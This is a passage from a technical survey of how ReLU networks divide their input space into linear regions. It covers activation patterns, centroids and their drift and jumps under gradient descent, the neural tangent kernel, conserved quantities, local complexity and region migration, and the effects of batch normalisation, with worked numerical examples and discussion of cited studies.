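| Jacobian and intercept | 30,730 numbers | one forward and ten backward passes | the region's walls |
| Activation pattern | 1,024 bits | one forward pass | nothing, if the weights are known |
| Graph of all regions | one node per region | out of reach for most networks | the affine maps |

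The activation pattern takes the least computation to obtain and, together with the weights, is the most complete description, since it determines the affine map and every wall of the region. Without the weights, it only labels the region. Counting the units that differ between two patterns treats a unit with a negligible effect the same as one that decides the class. Patterns from separately trained networks cannot be compared entry by entry, because unit 17 in one network does not correspond to unit 17 in another. Centroids and Jacobians can be compared this way because their entries correspond to input coordinates.

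Gaines and Bi use a version of the pattern with three values per unit: 1 for on, −1 for off and 0 on the unit's wall. For almost all weights, every region and every piece of wall has its own sequence of these values. They also study the graph that links each region to its neighbours, and prove that any two regions are joined by a path that crosses at most (m + 1)^ℓ walls, where m is the largest layer width and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. This bound does not depend on the input dimension. For the example layer the bound is 4, and the true maximum is 3, between (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). For the network in the table the bound is about 4.4 billion. In their experiments, regions that contained data points had more neighbours on average than regions without any.

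The graph records which regions are neighbours, information that the centroids and offsets lack. Because F is continuous, the affine functions of two neighbouring regions agree on their shared wall, so an input on the wall has equal powers with respect to both sites. The formula for the wall between two sites therefore gives the right hyperplane for neighbours, even in a deep network where the global rule fails. In the network with output weights (1,1,−2), the formula correctly places the wall between the sites (1,1) and (−1,−1), with offsets 2 and 6, at x₁ + x₂ = 1, but the global rule puts the two regions on the wrong sides of it. One known input inside each region is enough to correct this. It follows, again by derivation, that the centroids, the offsets, the list of neighbours and one input per region determine the whole partition, provided that the summed output bends at every wall.

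## How centroids and boundaries move under gradient descent

Training changes a network's weights and biases, and the centroids, offsets and walls change with them. Researchers usually follow training by computing the centroid at a few chosen inputs. That centroid can move for several reasons, some of them unrelated to the partition.

### Drift and jumps

A layer centroid is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units, so at a fixed input x it changes when one of those weight vectors changes or when a unit switches on or off at x. The example layer has weight vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and biases 0, 0 and −1. The input (0.2, 0.3) starts in the triangle with activation pattern (1,1,0). The table shows four separate changes to the layer.

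| Change | Centroid at (0.2, 0.3) | Centroid of (1,1,0) | Centroid of (1,1,1) | Wall of the changed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,2) | – |
| Unit 1's weights become (1, 0.2) | (1, 1.2) | (1, 1.2) | (2, 2.2) | tilts to x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 0 |
| Unit 3's bias becomes −0.8 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,2) | moves to x₁ + x₂ = 0.8 |
| Unit 3's bias becomes −0.4 | (2,2) | (1,1) | (2,2) | moves to x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 |
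| Unit 3's weights and bias double, its output weight halves | (1,1) | (1,1) | (3,3) | stays at x₁ + x₂ = 1 |

Changing unit 1's weight vector shifts the centroid of every pattern in which the unit is on. Changing its bias moves the unit's boundary and changes the offset of each of those patterns by twice the change in the bias, but leaves every centroid where it is.

Changing unit 3's bias to −0.4 moves the centroid at the input (0.2, 0.3) from (1,1) to (2,2), although no region's centroid has changed. Unit 3's boundary crossed the input when the bias reached −0.5, which put the input in a different region. The centroid at a fixed input can therefore change gradually as the weights change, and abruptly when a boundary crosses the input.

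A centroid can jump without a jump in the output. With a linear output of weights (1, 1, −2), the network centroid at (0.2, 0.3) jumps from (1,1) to (−1,−1) when unit 3's wall passes that point. The output stays at 0.5 as the wall passes, because unit 3 computes zero at its own wall. It then falls smoothly to 0.3 as unit 3's bias rises to −0.4.

For one training step, one can separate the two effects exactly. Let qₖ be 1 if unit k is on at x before the step and 0 otherwise, and let primes mark the values after the step. Then

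μ′(x) − μ(x) = the sum of qₖ(wₖ′ − wₖ) + the sum of (qₖ′ − qₖ)wₖ′

The first sum is the drift and the second is the jump. Suppose a step changes unit 3's weights to (1.2, 1) and its bias to −0.5. Unit 3 now computes 0.04 at (0.2, 0.3), so it switches on, and the centroid moves from (1, 1) to (2.2, 2). The drift is zero and the jump is (1.2, 1). Using the new pattern in the first sum and the old weights in the second would instead give a drift of (0.2, 0) and a jump of (1, 1). The two versions differ by the change in pattern times the change in weights, which is small when the weights change little in each step. For the network centroid with one hidden layer, v̄ₖwₖ replaces wₖ, where v̄ₖ is again the sum of unit k's weights to all the outputs. Changes in the output weights then also contribute to the drift, although they don't move any wall.

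### What centroid movement implies about the partition

If the activation pattern at x is the same before and after a step, the layer centroid moves only through changes in the weights of the active units. If the pattern has changed, at least one boundary has passed over x. These cases can't be distinguished from the centroid alone, so a study of the partition also has to record the activation patterns.

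A centroid that stays still is even less informative. In the table, raising unit 3's bias to −0.8 moves a wall towards the input and shrinks the triangle, but the centroid stays at (0.2, 0.3) and the offset stays at 2. Both depend only on the units that are on, and unit 3 is off. The wall can therefore move arbitrarily close to the input without changing either number, and both jump when it reaches the input. Locating the wall also requires the centroid and offset of the region on its other side. Here the offset of (1,1,1) rises from 6 to 6.4, and the formula for the wall between two sites then gives x₁ + x₂ = 0.8.

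Conversely, layer centroids can move while the partition stays put, as they do under the rescaling in the last row of the table.

### One unit ties many regions together

Balestriero and colleagues prove that updating a single unit changes the centroids and offsets of several regions, and add that one cannot, in general, modify one region without changing anything else. A few weights determine all of a layer's centroids, so some relations between the centroids hold throughout training. In the example layer, the centroid of (1,1,0) equals the sum of the centroids of (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) for any weights.

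Because of this coupling, training on one input changes regions far from it. A gradient step on the input (2, −0.5) updates the weights and biases of units 1 and 3, the only units that are on at that input. This changes the centroids of five of the seven regions. The other two, (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), keep their centroids and offsets but still change shape, because unit 1's wall is part of their border.

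In a network with more than one layer, changing an earlier unit's bias also moves the walls of later units. In the two-layer example, the fourth unit computes z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃ − 0.25, and its wall crosses the region (1,1,1) along x₁ + x₂ = 1.75. If unit 3's bias rises from −1 to −0.8, unit 3's own wall moves from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to 0.8, while the fourth unit's wall in that region moves twice as far, from 1.75 to 1.35. In the triangle, where unit 3 is off, the fourth unit's wall stays at x₁ + x₂ = 0.25.

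Balestriero and colleagues connect the coupling to weight sharing and to implicit regularisation, a preference for some solutions that is not part of the loss, but they do not test the connection. The coupling does explain why the centroids of regions without training data change during training.

### The neural tangent kernel

The movement caused by gradient descent follows a known equation. It is easiest to state for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights θ move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Take a network with one output and n training inputs xₚ. Let rₚ be the residual at xₚ, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output there. For a classifier with two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the residual is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. By the chain rule, the output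 at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = (η/n) · the sum over p of Θ(x, xₚ)·rₚ

where η is the learning rate and Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with hidden outputs zₖ and output weights vₖ, the kernel is

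Θ(x, x′) = the sum of zₖ(x)zₖ(x′) + (x·x′) · (the sum of vₖ² over the units that are on at both inputs)

The first part comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so adding hidden biases changes x·x′ to x·x′ + 1.

If the kernel stays nearly constant during training, the network is in the linear regime, so called because the output is close to a linear function of the weights θ, although it can still be highly nonlinear in the input x. If the kernel changes substantially, the network is in the feature-learning regime. Walker and colleagues' 2026 paper on sparse data defines the linear regime by a kernel whose time derivative is exactly zero. Hardly any finite network that learns would meet this definition, so in practice the difference between the regimes is a matter of degree.

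The same calculation gives the movement of the centroid. Leaving out the moments when units switch, Walker and colleagues find in *GrokAlign* that, for one output,

dμ(x)/dt = (η/n) · the sum over p of rₚ · (A(x, xₚ)·xₚ + the sum of zₖ(xₚ)wₖ over the units that are on at x)

where A(x, xₚ) is the sum of vₖ² over the units that are on at both inputs. Each training input thus pulls the centroid at x towards itself, or pushes it away if its residual is negative, and the strength depends on which active units the two inputs share. The second term adds a combination of the hidden weight vectors.

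Suppose the network with output weights (1, 1, −2) takes one training step on the input (2,1) with ηr = 0.01. Units 1 and 2 are on at both (2,1) and (0.2, 0.3), so A = 2, and the centroid at (0.2, 0.3) moves by 0.01 · (2·(2,1) + 2·(1,0) + 1·(0,1)) = (0.06, 0.03). This moves the triangle's centroid from (1,1) to about (1.06, 1.03), although the training input is outside the triangle. The kernel between the two inputs is 0.7 + 1.7 × 2 = 4.1, so the output at (0.2, 0.3) rises by about 0.041. The step also raises the kernel to about 4.29, so even a step this small involves some feature learning.

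### What the theorems about centroid dynamics add

In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues concentrate on the inner product of an input with its centroid, x·μ(x). Their theorem for two-layer networks with one output and no biases states that

d(x·μ(x))/dt = (η/n) · the sum over p of Θ(x, xₚ)·rₚ

The right-hand side is the same as in the equation for the output. Without biases, this is because the intercept is zero, so x·μ(x) is the sum of the outputs. For a single output, x·μ(x) is f(x) itself, and the theorem is the usual kernel equation in other notation. With biases, x·μ(x) and the sum of the outputs differ by the intercept. At (2,1), the example network has x·μ(x) = −3 but an output of −1, because its intercept is 2.

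A changing inner product does not imply a changing kernel, and so does not imply feature learning, although Walker and colleagues infer both from the 2025 theorem. If the kernel is constant and the residuals are not zero, the output still changes, as it must for a network in the linear regime to learn anything.

The theorem was checked on a two-layer network trained to separate zeros from ones in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 4,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. Two quantities were tracked for one training image: its inner product with its centroid, and the average kernel between it and the other images. The inner product, which is the network's output for that image, changed while the kernel was changing. Feature learning was identified from the kernel, and the centroid added no separate evidence.

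The 2026 paper repairs the inference by using a second derivative. Differentiating the kernel equation once more gives two terms:

- the residuals times the rate of change of the kernel;
- the kernel times the rate of change of the residuals.

Walker and colleagues assume that the network has memorised the training data, meaning that the residuals no longer change. The second term is then zero, so a nonzero second derivative of the inner product implies that the kernel is changing.

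The assumption is too strong if taken literally. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate of η times the squared length of its gradient. With squared error or cross-entropy, if the residuals are constant, so is the loss. Its gradient is then zero, and neither the weights nor the centroids move. Weight decay can keep the weights moving while the residuals stay fixed, but it adds a term that the proof does not include, because shrinking both layers at a rate λ reduces x·μ(x) at a rate of 2λ. The theorem is therefore best read as an approximation for late training, when the residuals change much more slowly than the kernel. Even then, one can check whether the kernel is changing by measuring it directly, as in the 2025 experiment.

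Both papers also leave out the jumps in the centroid that occur when a unit switches. The 2026 proof sets these moments aside as "measure-zero events" because they occupy no time. Without biases, this doesn't affect the inner product x·μ(x). Unit k switches at x when wₖ·x = 0, so the jump in the centroid, a multiple of wₖ, is perpendicular to x. But the jumps do matter for the centroid itself, because each one is finite and integrating the equation for dμ/dt over training gives only the drift between them. The angle between x and μ(x) also generally changes each time a boundary crosses x, even though the inner product does not.

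### Quantities that gradient flow keeps constant

Gradient flow cannot make the change in the last row of the first table, where unit 3's weights and bias double and its output weight halves. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives such restrictions from symmetries. If some transformation of the weights leaves the loss unchanged for every dataset, the gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of that transformation. For a ReLU unit, this means that ‖wₖ‖² + cₖ² − ‖vₖ‖² stays constant under gradient flow, where vₖ is the vector of the unit's output weights. Rescaling unit 3 would change this quantity from 3 − 4 = −1 to 12 − 1 = 11. Layer centroids therefore never move by rescaling alone under gradient flow. Finite steps, weight decay and other optimisers all weaken this guarantee.

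Softmax classifiers obey a further restriction, which matters more for the network centroid. Let the last layer be linear, with C outputs, and let zₖ(x) now stand for its inputs, the features. The weights from feature k to the C classes form one column of the weight matrix, with sum v̄ₖ. Adding the same number to a whole column shifts all the logits equally, which the softmax ignores. The gradient shows the consequence directly. For feature k and class c, it is

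−(1/n) · the sum over p of rₚ꜀·zₖ(xₚ)

where the residual rₚ꜀ is 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct class, and minus the predicted probability for every other class. The residuals at each input add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Each column of the gradient therefore also adds up to zero, and no gradient step changes v̄ₖ.

This holds exactly for steps of any size and any batch of data, because the column sum is a linear function of the weights. The quantity ‖wₖ‖² + cₖ² − ‖vₖ‖² is quadratic, and finite steps slowly change it. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) bounds the average error by a term that grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size. It also proves that the column sums, one for each feature, are the only independent quantities that a softmax layer conserves, and that this result carries over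 when the layer sits on top of a ResNet or a simplified transformer. Its definition requires a conserved quantity to stay constant for every dataset. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that this may look overly restrictive, since more quantities could be conserved on a particular dataset.

With weight decay at rate λ, the column sums shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) regardless of the data. Kunin and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, which they trained on 200 object classes for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. The measured column sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. In their convention, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, which comes to about 3,900 with their batch size of 256 and 100,000 training images. A weight decay of 0.0001 then leaves 68 per cent of each initial column sum, while 0.005 leaves practically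 nothing. Momentum, which averages gradients over time, doesn't change the sums on its own. The sums oscillated as they decayed to zero when weight decay was combined with a very high momentum of 0.99.

### Centroids of softmax classifiers

The network centroid of such a classifier is

μ(x) = the sum over k of v̄ₖ · (the gradient of feature k at x)

Training changes the features and their gradients, but under plain gradient descent the coefficients v̄ₖ keep the values that the random initialisation gave them.

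The coefficients don't affect the rest of the network either. Suppose we copy a classifier before training and add a number aₖ to every weight in column k of the copy's last layer. The two networks predict the same probabilities. Their gradients are also the same, because the error signal for feature k is the sum of column k's entries multiplied by the residuals. The residuals add up to zero, so adding aₖ doesn't change this sum. The two networks therefore have identical features and probabilities throughout training, but their centroids differ by C times the sum over k of aₖ times the gradient of feature k. Choosing aₖ = −v̄ₖ/C makes the copy's centroid zero at every input throughout training.

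The two-output network from the previous section, with output weights (1,1,1) and (1,1,−1), has column sums 2, 2 and 0. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.98 at (2,1). If the correct label there is class 2, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers this probability to 0.58, but the network centroid at (2,1) stays at (2,2). Units 1 and 2 have equal weights to both classes, so their input weights do not change. Unit 3's input weights do change, but its column sum is zero. The centroid starts to move at the second step, because the first step gives units 1 and 2 different weights to the two classes.

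An appendix to *GrokAlign* covers classifiers with several outputs and uses the same fact about residuals to drop the last-layer term from the equation. What remains moves the centroid at x along each training input xₚ, with the coefficient

the sum of (rₚ·vₖ)·v̄ₖ over the units that are on at both inputs

Walker and colleagues interpret this as a pull that aligns a training input's centroid with the input. The pull exists for a single output with a positive residual, because the coefficient is then rₚ times a sum of squares. With a two-class softmax, it may not exist. At the training input, each active unit adds to the coefficient its squared weight to the correct class minus its squared weight to the wrong class, multiplied by the size of the residual. The centroid moves towards the input if the active units' squared weights to the correct class have the larger total, and away from it otherwise.

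The centroid can still be a useful probe when its coefficients are fixed and random. If the gradients of all the features at x become multiples of x, so does every weighted sum of them, and a large change in the features will usually show up in a random combination of them. But the coefficients cannot reflect how much the classifier relies on each feature. Under weight decay, the centroid also tends to shrink as the column sums do, even if the features and the predictions barely change. This agrees with the 2026 paper, in which Walker and colleagues derive the Jacobians that minimise the loss under a limit on their size. For cross-entropy, the rows of these Jacobians at a training input add up to zero, so the centroid is zero.

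### Adaptive optimisers and squared error

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. The steps within a column then no longer add up to zero, so the column sums change. Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified Adam in which each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces the loss. For one training example and ten classes, an active feature's weight to the correct class rises by one step and its nine other weights each fall by one step, so the column sum falls by eight steps. With two classes, the two gradient entries are always equal and opposite, so Adam without weight decay still conserves the sum.

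In two-layer linear networks, Marcotte and colleagues found computationally that the usual conserved quantities disappear under the simplified Adam, except when each layer has a single weight. The argument with the copied classifier still holds, because adding a constant to a column changes no gradient and Adam computes its steps from the gradients alone, so the copy and the original receive the same updates. Adam therefore makes the column sums depend on the training run, but the loss still does not depend on their values. This matters for the evidence on centroids because four of the five settings in which the 2026 paper measures the timing of delayed generalisation use AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay.

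With squared error and targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the residuals at an input add up to twice the difference between 1 and the summed output. This is generally not zero, so training changes the column sums and pushes the summed output towards 1 at every training input. In a network without biases, x·μ(x) is the summed output, so it equals 1 at every training input once the network fits the targets exactly. As long as the fit holds, the centroid can move only perpendicular to the input, and the cosine of the angle between them can rise only if the centroid gets shorter.

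## How the partition changes over a training run

The centroid at a fixed input does not change while a wall approaches that input, so following centroids through training reveals little about where the walls go. Researchers have to locate the walls directly, either by drawing the regions on a small flat piece of the input space or by counting the walls close to chosen inputs. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) uses both methods on the same networks.

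### Drawing the regions on a slice

SplineCam, released in 2023 by Humayun, Balestriero and two co-authors, draws regions exactly. The user picks a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as a square through three training images, and the program uses the network's weights to compute where each unit's boundary crosses the slice.

The program repeats the layer-by-layer subdivision described earlier, but only on the slice. Because the slice is flat, each wall cuts the polygons left by earlier layers along straight lines, which keeps the calculation small enough to find every region that meets the slice.

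The drawing is exact only within the slice. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a two-dimensional slice through it leaves out 782 directions, and a region boundary can pass very close to the image without crossing the slice anywhere near it.

### Counting the walls near an input

To follow whole training runs, Humayun and colleagues estimate local complexity at about a thousand inputs at a time, using a three-step method for each input.

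1. Pick P random directions at right angles to one another and mark the two points at distance r from x along each. These 2P points are the corners of a small diamond-shaped neighbourhood of x. The usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005.
2. Compute each first-layer unit's value before the ReLU at every corner, and count the units whose value is positive at some corners and negative at others.
3. Pass the corners through the first layer, repeat the count for the second layer, and so on.

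For the input (0.2, 0.3) in the two-layer example, with the coordinate axes as directions and r = 0.28, the corners are (0.48, 0.3), (−0.08, 0.3), (0.2, 0.58) and (0.2, 0.02). Unit 1 changes sign because x₁ is negative at one corner, while units 2 and 3 keep the same sign. Unit 4 has values 0.53, 0.05, 0.53 and −0.03 at these corners, so it also changes sign, and the local complexity is 2. With r = 0.1, the local complexity is 0.

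For the first layer the count is exact, because a flat wall passes through the neighbourhood exactly when there are corners on both sides of it. In later layers the count can be too low, because the earlier layers fold the neighbourhood and the method does not account for the folds. Suppose there is only one direction, with corners (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). The fourth unit's value is −0.05 at both, so the method counts nothing, although the segment between the corners crosses that unit's wall twice, at x₁ + x₂ = 0.25 and at x₁ + x₂ = 1.75. The count cannot be too high, because a unit whose value has different signs at two corners is zero somewhere between them, so its wall crosses the neighbourhood.

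Humayun and colleagues measured how strongly a convolutional network distorts such neighbourhoods around 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The distortion stayed small up to a radius of 0.014, and at larger radii it grew almost exponentially with depth. They also compared the estimate with SplineCam's exact region counts around 500 training images, at 20 points in the training of a three-layer MNIST network, and found that the two rose and fell together.

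The neighbourhood typically extends much less than its radius r towards a wall. A wall at distance d from x cuts it only if d is less than r times the largest inner product between the wall's unit normal and one of the P directions. In 784 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given normal, and the largest of 25 such inner products is typically about 0.08. With r = 0.005, the count therefore covers walls within about 0.0004 of the image. The attacks that Humayun and colleagues use to test robustness change each pixel by 0.03 or more, which can move an MNIST image by 0.84, about 2,000 times as far. They report similar curves at larger radii, but in their shallowest MNIST network the late fall appears at a coarse radius and not at a fine one.

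### The fall, the rise and the final fall

The clearest results come from a four-layer network of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the data first fell, then rose while the network fit its training set, then fell again from about step 10,000. Robustness began to improve at about the same step. Humayun and colleagues measured it as accuracy on adversarial examples, test images that an algorithm alters slightly to make the network misclassify them. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Its robustness started to improve after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy after 200,000.

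During the final fall, local complexity in the MNIST network also dropped around random points, so the walls had to be gathering somewhere the probes did not cover. SplineCam slices through three training images showed the walls crowding along the decision boundary and the regions around the images becoming large. Humayun and colleagues called this "region migration". Units in the deeper layers contributed most to the pattern.

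They counted regions in another MNIST network of the same size. They had multiplied its initial weights by eight, which makes ordinary test accuracy rise late as well. At step 95,381, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two squares of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The density was about three times as high near the boundary. These counts come from four squares at one step in one network, so they show where the regions were but not that they had moved there. The evidence for movement comes from the slices taken over training and the local-complexity curves. In this network, the walls repeatedly gathered at the decision boundary and spread out again, and robustness peaked each time they gathered.

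Wider networks and larger batches made the final fall happen earlier. Training on more randomly labelled digits, which the network can only memorise, delayed it. The results for weight decay are hard to reconcile because one summary lists it as a cause of delay, while the discussion reports that it delayed the fall at some strengths and hastened it at others.

Humayun and colleagues offer only a partial explanation. A classifier's output changes most at the decision boundary, so a good piecewise-affine approximation should have most of its pieces there. They do not explain why the pieces concentrate there so late in training.

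### Bounds that connect walls, rank and gradients

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, set out to explain these observations. They study networks with one output and define local complexity as a density that does not jump when a wall shifts slightly. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and ask how much wall to expect per unit of volume around an input, averaged over the data. Each unit contributes approximately

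(length of the gradient of the unit's value) × (probability density that its noisy wall passes through the input)

provided that a chain of active units connects it to the output.

For unit 3 of the example layer, the gradient at (0.2, 0.3) has length √2. The unit switches when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and here the sum is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the density is 0.48 and the contribution is 0.68. Doubling unit 3's weights and bias and halving its output weight lowers the contribution to 0.31, because the same noise now moves the wall only half as far. Like the layer centroid, this measure depends on the scale of the weights, so part of any change in it during training may come from changes in that scale. The count of sign changes does not depend on the scale.

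Patel and Montúfar prove three kinds of bound:

- Local complexity is low if the Jacobians of the intermediate layers have low rank over the data, so networks that compress their inputs into few dimensions have few walls near them.
- Local complexity is at most a constant times a power of the smallest weight norm that can represent the function, which suggests a role for weight decay.
- The average length of the output's gradient over the data is at most a multiple of the local complexity, up to small correction terms. The multiple grows with the steepness of the later layers.

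They also repeated the MNIST experiment with the same architecture, 1,000 images and initial weights twice the standard size. Local complexity and average gradient length both dropped late in training, while robustness rose.

This supports one half of region migration, the thinning of walls near data. The bounds hold at any moment in training and do not involve the decision boundary, so they do not predict where the walls go or when. Patel and Montúfar describe the training dynamics of local complexity as an open problem. In some of their runs, gradient length and local complexity did not rise and fall together, because the steepness of the later layers also changed.

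### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A count of walls after training is more informative when compared with the number expected without training. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) derive that number for networks with random Gaussian weights. A first-layer unit on a line computes wt + c at position t, so it switches at t = −c/w, which follows a Cauchy distribution because it is a ratio of two Gaussian variables. If w and c both have variance 1, the switch falls between −1 and 1 with probability ½, so 16 units should produce an average of 8 switches there and cut the interval into 9 pieces. Their simulations gave an average of 8.94 pieces. For deeper layers, the formula is exact only in the limit of wide layers, but it is already close at widths of 16 to 64.

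They then counted the walls on straight segments between pairs of patients in a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 measurements per case. The segments joined two malignant cases, two benign cases or one of each, and control segments joined random points. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the formula predicted 47.1 walls on a segment between two malignant cases and 71.0 on a between-class segment. The measured averages before training were 46.5 and 70.6. Because between-class segments already crossed more walls before training, only the change during training is informative.

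The table gives that change in per cent, averaged over ten ways of splitting the data and five random initialisations for each.

| Segment | Two hidden layers, total | Three hidden layers, total | Three hidden layers, first layer | Three hidden layers, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both malignant | −24.1 | −27.3 | −7.7 | −48.5 |
| Both benign | −22.5 | −25.9 | −7.6 | −45.1 |
| One of each | +18.6 | +15.5 | +7.6 | +30.5 |
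| Random points | −4.3 | −9.2 | 0.0 | −17.7 |

For each of the three kinds of segment between patients, the total change had the same sign in all 50 combinations of split and initialisation. Unlike a segment within a class, a segment between two correctly classified cases of different classes has to cross the decision boundary, so the result is consistent with walls gathering there. The larger changes in deeper layers are consistent with the MNIST slices.

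Özkan and Hirsch nevertheless treat their result as distinct from region migration, for good reason. The count covers a whole segment, so it does not show whether the added walls lie near the boundary or near the patients at either end. The timing also differs, because the change built up steadily, with no separate late stage, and was nearly complete by epochs 150 to 300. Training lasted 300 epochs, each a single step on the full training set. Their study is good evidence that training redistributes walls according to class, but it used one small dataset and does not cover what happens after tens of thousands of steps.

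### Batch normalisation pulls walls towards the data

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's value using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training examples. Humayun and colleagues found that it largely prevents the late changes. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, local complexity was higher, the first fall disappeared and robustness did not rise late. Local complexity did eventually drop, but by less than without batch normalisation. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising. This exception is important because Humayun and colleagues describe batch normalisation as nearly universal in high-performing networks, but left it out of their main experiments.

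This happens because batch normalisation places each wall relative to the batch's mean and standard deviation. If a unit's value u has mean m and standard deviation s over the batch, batch normalisation replaces u with γ(u − m)/s + β, where γ and β are learned. The ReLU then switches where u = m − (β/γ)s. For unit 3 and the batch (0.2, 0.3) and (2, 1), the sums x₁ + x₂ are 0.5 and 3, with mean 1.75 and standard deviation 1.25. With β = 0, the wall is at x₁ + x₂ = 1.75 and passes through the mean of the batch, whatever unit 3's own bias is. With β = 0.4 and γ = 1, it moves to 1.25. A wall can move far from the data only if β grows relative to γ.

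Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, prove this for general piecewise-affine activation functions and count regions exactly for two-dimensional inputs. After 100 epochs on one synthetic dataset, a layer of 128 units had 6,552 regions in a box around the data's mean with batch normalisation and 2,238 without it. Three layers of 128 units had 161,100 regions with it and 29,351 without. For the single layer, at least 95 per cent of the difference came from walls crossing each other inside the box, and the rest from additional walls entering it.

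Exact counts are not feasible for real images, so they measured how far the walls are from the data mean, in each layer's own input space. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the share of walls cutting a box around that mean was at least as large with batch normalisation as without it, at every box radius from 0.01 upwards.

Whether batch normalisation always increases the number of regions depends on two hypotheses about trained networks, which Qi and colleagues test but do not prove. Their boxes also surround the mean of the dataset, which may be far from any example. Their work helps explain why region migration weakens under batch normalisation, but they did not look for migration.

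### Pulling walls towards the data on purpose

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, do the reverse of region migration early in training. They penalize the size of each unit's value before the activation function and reduce the penalty as training goes on. Inside the region that contains an input x, a unit's value z is an affine function of the input with gradient a, and the distance from x to the unit's wall, extended beyond the region if necessary, is |z|/‖a‖. The penalty is based on the fact that a smaller |z| puts the wall closer to x if ‖a‖ stays the same.

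That condition matters because the penalty does not enforce it. At (0.2, 0.3), unit 3 has value −0.5 and its wall is 0.35 away. Halving the unit's weights and bias halves the value but does not move the wall. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, without gaining any regions near the data.

In experiments with 500 random points in a square, networks trained with the penalty had more regions in the square by exact count, with and without batch normalisation. Their test accuracy was also higher for most of the training run. On ImageNet, four standard architectures learned faster in the early epochs with the penalty but ended with about the same accuracy as without it. Wei and colleagues did not count regions on ImageNet, so the faster learning there may have a cause other than an increase in regions.

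These results fit the middle stage in the account by Humayun and colleagues, in which walls gather around the data while the network learns to fit it. They do not address the final stage, in which the number of walls near the data falls. It would be useful to test whether networks that start with extra walls near the data become robust later or end up less robust, but Wei and colleagues report only accuracy, loss and region counts.

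### When activation patterns settle

Another way to follow the partition is to record activation patterns at fixed inputs. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 combinations of model and dataset, from small fully connected networks to transformers, recording only the ReLU parts of the transformers. After each batch, they measured the average change in the weights and the fraction of units that had switched on or off at a fixed set of validation inputs. They rescaled both curves to a common range and compared their averages over the run.

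On average, the curve for the weights was 3.85 times as high as the curve for the patterns, meaning that most switching happened early and the weights kept changing afterward. Four transformers with ratios between 7 and 12 raise this average, and the median is about 2.7. The exception was a fully connected network on MNIST, with a ratio of 0.71. Because the curves were rescaled, the ratios compare their shapes and do not measure how many steps sooner the patterns settle.

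Settled activation patterns at the validation inputs are compatible with region migration, a late change in the partition. A unit switches at an input only when its wall passes over that input, so a wall can move away from all the validation inputs towards the decision boundary without changing any of their patterns. Settled patterns are equally compatible with walls that have stopped moving, so these measurements do not show whether migration occurs. A study of migration would need the distance |z|/‖a‖ for each unit as well as its state.

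Training length explains part of the disagreement between the studies. The final fall in the MNIST network started near step 10,000. Özkan and Hirsch trained for 300 steps, and Qi and colleagues trained on points in the plane for about 400. Steps are not strictly comparable between set-ups, but neither study was likely to reach such a stage. Pérez-Corral and colleagues stopped each run once validation performance levelled off, whereas Humayun and colleagues observed migration long after that point.

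Region migration is compatible with the 2019 finding by Balestriero and colleagues that no region contained more than one image at any stage of training, even without considering training length. A single wall between two images is enough to keep them in separate regions, and local complexity falls when some of the nearest walls move away from each image. The regions around the images can therefore grow much larger while each still holds a single image.

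### Consequences for centroids near the data

When the walls around a training image move away, a larger neighbourhood of the image shares its centroid. Local bending, measured earlier by how much centroids differ between nearby points, then decreases unless the remaining walls bend the function more sharply. Near the decision boundary, centroids should instead change often over short distances. The slices by Humayun and colleagues partly support this, since the Jacobian was largest in the regions along the boundary. In a softmax classifier, though, part or all of the change in the Jacobian at the boundary can cancel in the centroid.

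For a network with one output, the gradient is the network centroid, so Patel and Montúfar's bound on gradient length also bounds the length of the centroid. Few walls near the data therefore imply short centroids there, as long as the later layers do not become steeper. A short centroid means that the output is nearly flat around the image, so it is harder to change with a small perturbation.

None of this determines the direction of a centroid. As walls retreat, the region around an image can grow whichever way its centroid points. If activation patterns at the data settle early, most later movement of the centroids there is drift. A drifting centroid can turn towards or away from its image without any change in the number of walls nearby.

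## Centroids that point along the training data: alignment, robustness and delayed generalisation

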